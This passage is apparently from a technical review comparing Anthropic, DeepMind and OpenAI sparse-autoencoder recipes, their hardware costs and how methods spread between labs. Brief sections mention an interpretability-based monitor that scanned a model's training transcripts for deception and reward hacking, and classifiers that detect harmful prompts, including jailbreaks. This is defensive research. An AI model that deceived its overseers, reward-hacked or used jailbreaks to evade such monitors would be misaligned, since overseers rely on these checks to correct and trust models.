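OpenAI continued to use the same dictionary. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used it to study the latents that the harmful training had made less active, and found several related to helpful assistants. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) added another method for picking out the relevant latents. Both posts are about how to use a trained SAE.

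### The recipes side by side

Wang and colleagues don't list the decoder length or how the encoder is initialized, but they refer to OpenAI's 2024 paper for more detail. The table therefore uses the 2024 values for those two entries.

| | Anthropic, January 2025 | DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 SAEs | OpenAI, GPT-4o SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | TopK, $k = 64$ |
| Sparsity term | Tanh of each contribution's size | Squared distance from a target L0, plus a frequency penalty | None |
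| Decoder length | Free in training, rescaled to 1 afterwards | 1 | 1 (2024 value) |
| Start of the encoder | Decoder's transpose times $n/m$, with biases chosen from data | Decoder's transpose, with biases of zero | Parallel to the decoder (2024 value) |
| Dead latents | Pre-act loss and starting biases | No separate loss | AuxK loss |
| Reconstruction loss | Whole SAE | Nested groups | Whole SAE |

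None of the three labs still uses an L1 penalty. All three initialize each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and end with decoder directions of length 1. Anthropic and DeepMind use the same encoder design, including the activation function, but their sparsity terms have different effects. With Anthropic's, a researcher sets the penalty per active latent and finds out the L0 after training. With DeepMind's, the researcher chooses a target L0 in advance, as with OpenAI's $k$.

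### A dictionary in a 2026 system card

System cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, can show whether a lab still uses SAEs but may not give enough detail to identify the design. Anthropic used an SAE to examine Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* (April 2026). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic trained the SAE on a version of the model from partway through its later training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's latents included some for strategic manipulation, unsafe code and guilt over wrongdoing.

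*Section 4b* of the summary also describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored them using latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This is a practical use of an SAE on one of Anthropic's most capable models. The summary gives the SAE's position in the model but not its activation function, size or L0, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was still following the January 2025 recipe.

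For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its *natural language autoencoders* as well as SAEs. This method trains Claude to explain its own activations in words, instead of splitting them into latents as SAEs do.

### DeepMind's change of priority

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team had spent years judging SAEs by reconstruction and by how interpretable their latents looked. It now wanted to know whether SAEs helped with a task that mattered outside SAE research, and chose detecting prompts in which a user intends harm.

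Smith and colleagues compared a classifier built on SAE latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. They expected the SAE classifier to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. To test this, they trained on 4,046 examples from some datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and tested on 3,850 examples from others, including harmless prompts that looked harmful.

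The team measured each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on held-out familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. Classifiers that used about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on familiar prompts, but they were distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

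Smith and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the gap. The original SAEs had not trained on real chat responses, so they fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. This barely lowered the score on familiar prompts but lowered it by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or by 0.039 after fine-tuning. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered for the task.

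The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison may slightly understate what the SAEs contributed.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote a broader study of probing that reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at identifying misleading cues and poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team, added that SAE classifiers did not consistently beat the alternatives even in difficult conditions, and that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. If so, much of the 2024 competition between activation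 functions was over a measure with little bearing on tasks such as probing.

Marks, who worked at Anthropic, disputed what the probing results showed. He argued that even classifiers built on a perfect SAE might not generalise much better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. Smith and colleagues had themselves considered that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model.

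A DeepMind researcher replied that probing was only one reason for the decision. SAEs had also failed on several other tasks, problems such as absorption and missing features had accumulated, and the successes seemed narrow or contrived. Marks accepted many of these reasons but thought that some of them counted against interpretability research in general. His objection weakens the probing experiment as a test of SAE quality, but it gives less support to SAEs as a practical tool for this task, since another method worked almost perfectly with far less compute.

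Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help with unexplained failures in models, and OpenAI used them this way three months later in its work on emergent misalignment. They recommended that further SAE research put much less effort into improving sparsity-fidelity curves and more into known faults, and gave Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example.

DeepMind followed this advice in Gemma Scope 2. The team wanted to see SAEs used to trace computations through models and debug strange behaviour, but wrote that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". DeepMind had introduced two new SAE encoders within four months in 2024. It reused the second for the single-layer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 and changed only the training.

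## Whether hardware, code and habit explain the differences

Path dependence means that earlier choices shape later ones because changing course takes extra work. If it shaped SAE designs, we would expect a lab to keep part of its recipe because its chips, code or tuned settings suit that part, even when tests show no advantage. We would also expect labs to be slow to adopt each other's ideas. No lab has published a full account of why it chose its design, so much of the case for or against path dependence is inferred from remarks about speed, reused code and untested settings.

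### Sorting and sparse kernels

Unlike ReLU and JumpReLU, TopK has to compare the pre-activations of different latents. This takes a partial sort, which finds the $k$ largest values without ordering the rest. The chips that labs use for training multiply matrices quickly but are much slower at sorting.

The search is harder when an SAE is too large for one chip. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE had about 33,000 latents on each of its 512 shards. With a ReLU, each shard's active latents could have been computed without data from the other shards. With TopK, the shards had to exchange their best candidates on every training step to find the overall top $k$. Gao and colleagues reduced this communication by limiting how many candidates each shard could send. Reducing it further would have required modifying the software library that passes data between the chips.

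OpenAI gained much more from having so few active latents. A training step on an SAE involves six large calculations:

1. Compute the pre-activations from the input.
2. Compute the reconstruction from the activations.
3. Find the gradient for the decoder weights.
4. Find the gradient for the activations.
5. Find the gradient for the encoder weights.
6. Find the gradient for the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input.

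Only the first of the six steps needs every latent. With $k = 32$, the reconstruction is a sum of 32 decoder directions, so multiplying the other 16 million by zero is wasted work. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, low-level programs that skip the zeros, for steps 2 to 5 and used a shortcut for step 6. Only one of the six calculations is still full-size, so the theoretical saving is up to sixfold. A naive implementation could be ten times slower than OpenAI's optimised one at the largest sizes.

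These savings come from sparsity, so a JumpReLU SAE with 32 active latents could have most of them too. TopK's extra advantage is probably that its memory use is predictable, because every token has exactly $k$ active latents from the first training step. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, by contrast, starts with about 10,000 active latents per input.

### Whether cost could have decided the designs

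DeepMind's hardware did not rule out TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind cited the partial sort that TopK requires as a disadvantage, but their own TopK runs used a fast approximate search that was already available in JAX, Google's software for numerical computing, and was based on an algorithm for Google's TPU chips.

For small SAEs at DeepMind, Lieberum and colleagues found that moving activations onto the chips took longer than the training step itself, in which case a faster activation function would save no time. DeepMind's storage system may also have made JumpReLU more practical. Reaching a chosen L0 with JumpReLU's standard loss takes several runs, which needed less compute at DeepMind because they could share stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues valued being able to vary sparsity and retrain at will. A lab that had to recompute its activations for each run would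 have had more reason to prefer a design with a fixed $k$. This link between storage and design is an inference, and DeepMind did not give it as a reason for choosing JumpReLU.

OpenAI did not list speed among its reasons for using TopK, which added communication between shards at the scale OpenAI cared about most. Anthropic gave no hardware reason for L1 or for its later JumpReLU recipe. In early 2024 it had accepted ghost gradients even though they roughly doubled the computation, so minimizing computation was not its only concern.

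Cost alone therefore doesn't explain the three designs, but it does explain some of the training settings, such as OpenAI's very large batches. OpenAI trained SAEs to convergence at different batch sizes and, with suitable settings, they reached about the same error, so batch size should matter little for a fully trained SAE.

The multi-layer models in Gemma Scope 2 are the best evidence for a hardware effect on design. In a naive implementation, computation grows with the square of the number of layers, so a four-layer model takes about 16 times as much as a single-layer one. Google DeepMind used a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels to reduce this to about four times. It typically trained these models with BatchTopK, although it used JumpReLU for the single-layer SAEs. If hardware influenced the design, we would expect this move towards TopK where training takes the most computation. But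 BatchTopK also makes it easy to lower L0 on a schedule, which DeepMind did over the first 50,000 steps, so the kernels may not have been the reason.

### Parts kept without a proven benefit

All three labs kept parts of their recipes that had little or no published support. The table also includes OpenAI's unit-length decoder, which had some published support.

| Lab | Part of the recipe | Test result | Stated reason |
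|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Decoder directions of length 1 | No change in the sparsity-fidelity curve without it | None for keeping it |
| OpenAI | Decoder directions of length 1 | Slightly lower error | The lower error |
| DeepMind | Subtracting the decoder bias from the input | No effect or a small gain | The occasional gain |
| OpenAI | Scaling the encoder at the start so that reconstructions match the inputs in length | No effect or slightly worse | Best possible start for an infinitely wide SAE |
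| DeepMind | Shuffling activations in groups of about a million | Not systematically tested | A guess that perfect shuffling would add little |
| Anthropic | Limiting the size of each gradient | None published | None |

DeepMind's decoder constraint is the closest match to path dependence. DeepMind kept it in Gemma Scope 2 after that test, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues had not fully explored the effects of removing it. However, their 2024 study also included a Gated SAE with free decoder lengths, so DeepMind's code could already train without the constraint. Removing it would have taken little work, which suggests that DeepMind kept it more out of habit, or for lack of a reason to change, than because switching was difficult.

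The Gemma Scope 2 team also adapted the earlier training code and largely kept the method of the first Gemma Scope, including the untested shuffling. The learning rate, batch size, momentum, bandwidth and starting threshold are the same in the JumpReLU paper and both releases, even though the language models and the loss changed. These settings may still have been good, since DeepMind had found that they transferred reliably between models. The shuffling is probably harmless too. In a short post, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, an outside replicator ranks shuffling last of five parts of the recipe and questions whether it matters at all.

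Anthropic acknowledged in both April 2024 and January 2025 that it had not tested every choice. In April it suggested that a better initialisation might let it stop limiting the size of gradients. The January recipe has a new initialisation but still limits the gradients. Anthropic may have tried removing the limit and found it still necessary, so this is only weak evidence of habit.

The teams also chose some details for convenience. Anthropic rescales its decoder directions after training to keep its analysis code simple. When a reader asked why JumpReLU training used a rectangular window for its gradient estimates, Rajamanoharan replied that the team had tried the simplest thing and it had worked. More elaborate windows would have added negligible computation.

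Anthropic gave up ghost gradients within about three months, and DeepMind replaced its gated encoder just as quickly, although inertia should also make labs reluctant to drop their own methods. Anthropic's views on two of the training improvements it listed in February 2024, a momentum setting and pruning, had changed by March, according to a note on the list. Its rule of accepting any simpler recipe with about the same loss also discourages keeping a method out of habit.

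### Ideas that crossed between labs

The labs also took up each other's ideas within months.

| Idea | Published by | Used by another lab |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss that trains dead latents on the reconstruction error | Anthropic, January 2024 | OpenAI's AuxK, June 2024 |
| Penalty weighted by decoder length | Anthropic, April 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4 baselines, June 2024; a DeepMind Gated SAE, July 2024 |
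| AuxK loss | OpenAI, June 2024 | DeepMind's TopK baselines, July 2024 |
| JumpReLU with a straight-through estimator | DeepMind, July 2024 | Anthropic's recipe, January 2025 |
| Sparse kernels | OpenAI, June 2024 | DeepMind's multi-layer models, December 2025 |

Some of these uses were only in baselines, which don't require a lab to change its main design, but others did change it. AuxK was part of OpenAI's largest SAE, and Anthropic's switch to JumpReLU replaced an activation function it had used since 2023. The switch is especially strong evidence against inertia because Anthropic had tuned L1 more than any other design. Even so, it had called TopK and Gated SAEs strong alternatives in June 2024.

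Anthropic used only part of DeepMind's method, combining JumpReLU with its own tanh penalty and input scaling. Its description of the recipe does not compare the tanh and L0 penalties. This fits a weaker kind of path dependence, in which a lab accepts an outside idea but builds it into its existing system.

The labs were also in direct contact. Gao and colleagues thanked Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for comments on a draft and other researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind for discussions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired its own *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* in 2024, which included replications of other work. The team also said in the update that it had trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL because independent researchers had succeeded with the residual streams of smaller models.

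Researchers who change employers could carry methods with them, and author lists suggest some movement. Neel Nanda co-wrote a 2021 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series before working on DeepMind's SAEs. Callum McDougall co-wrote Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet study and later led the work on Gemma Scope 2. Hoagy Cunningham co-wrote one of the first independent SAE papers in 2023 and then Anthropic's January 2025 recipe. Author lists don't give employment dates or show which methods people took with them. There is little sign that McDougall carried over Anthropic's recipe, because the single-layer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 follow DeepMind's earlier method. The release does include crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic introduced, but DeepMind could have learned of both from Anthropic's publications.

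### Library defaults and public releases

Researchers outside the labs have more reason to follow a default, because few can afford to compare designs themselves. They get many details of a recipe from software such as SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. Its guide, Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, lists JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as state of the art, and L1, TopK and Gated SAEs as legacy. The guide mentions in JumpReLU's favor that Anthropic and Gemma Scope use it.

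The first full example in the guide nevertheless trains an L1 SAE, a design that the same guide calls outdated. The example's penalty weight of 5, learning rate and schedules are the defaults that Anthropic published in April 2024. Decode Research also warns that the library's defaults may not be the best, and suggests copying the settings of a released SAE. Copying is a sensible way to save effort, but it can keep a setting in use long after the reason for it no longer applies.

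Settings can also change meaning when they move between systems. Decode Research says that DeepMind's version of JumpReLU needs more tuning than Anthropic's, and advises widening the gradient window if L0 doesn't fall. Its example for DeepMind's version scales 1,024-dimensional inputs as Anthropic does and uses a window, or bandwidth, of 0.01. DeepMind's own bandwidth would be 0.032 on that scale, more than three times as wide. Too narrow a window keeps SAEs from becoming sparse, so the conversion may cause some of the difficulty that library users have with DeepMind's method.

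The library can also make JumpReLU training look more common than it is. It saves BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs, so a count of released JumpReLU SAEs would include many whose thresholds were not trained with DeepMind's method.

Released SAEs influence research even when nobody copies their settings. OpenAI released its code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, while DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers much more capable models. Researchers who download Gemma Scope get JumpReLU even if they would have chosen something else. Sun and colleagues looked for meanings of dense latents mainly in Gemma Scope SAEs, and Chanin used a Gemma Scope SAE to measure the noise in SAE benchmarks. Their results come mostly from SAEs trained with DeepMind's 2024 method, though they may hold for SAEs in general.
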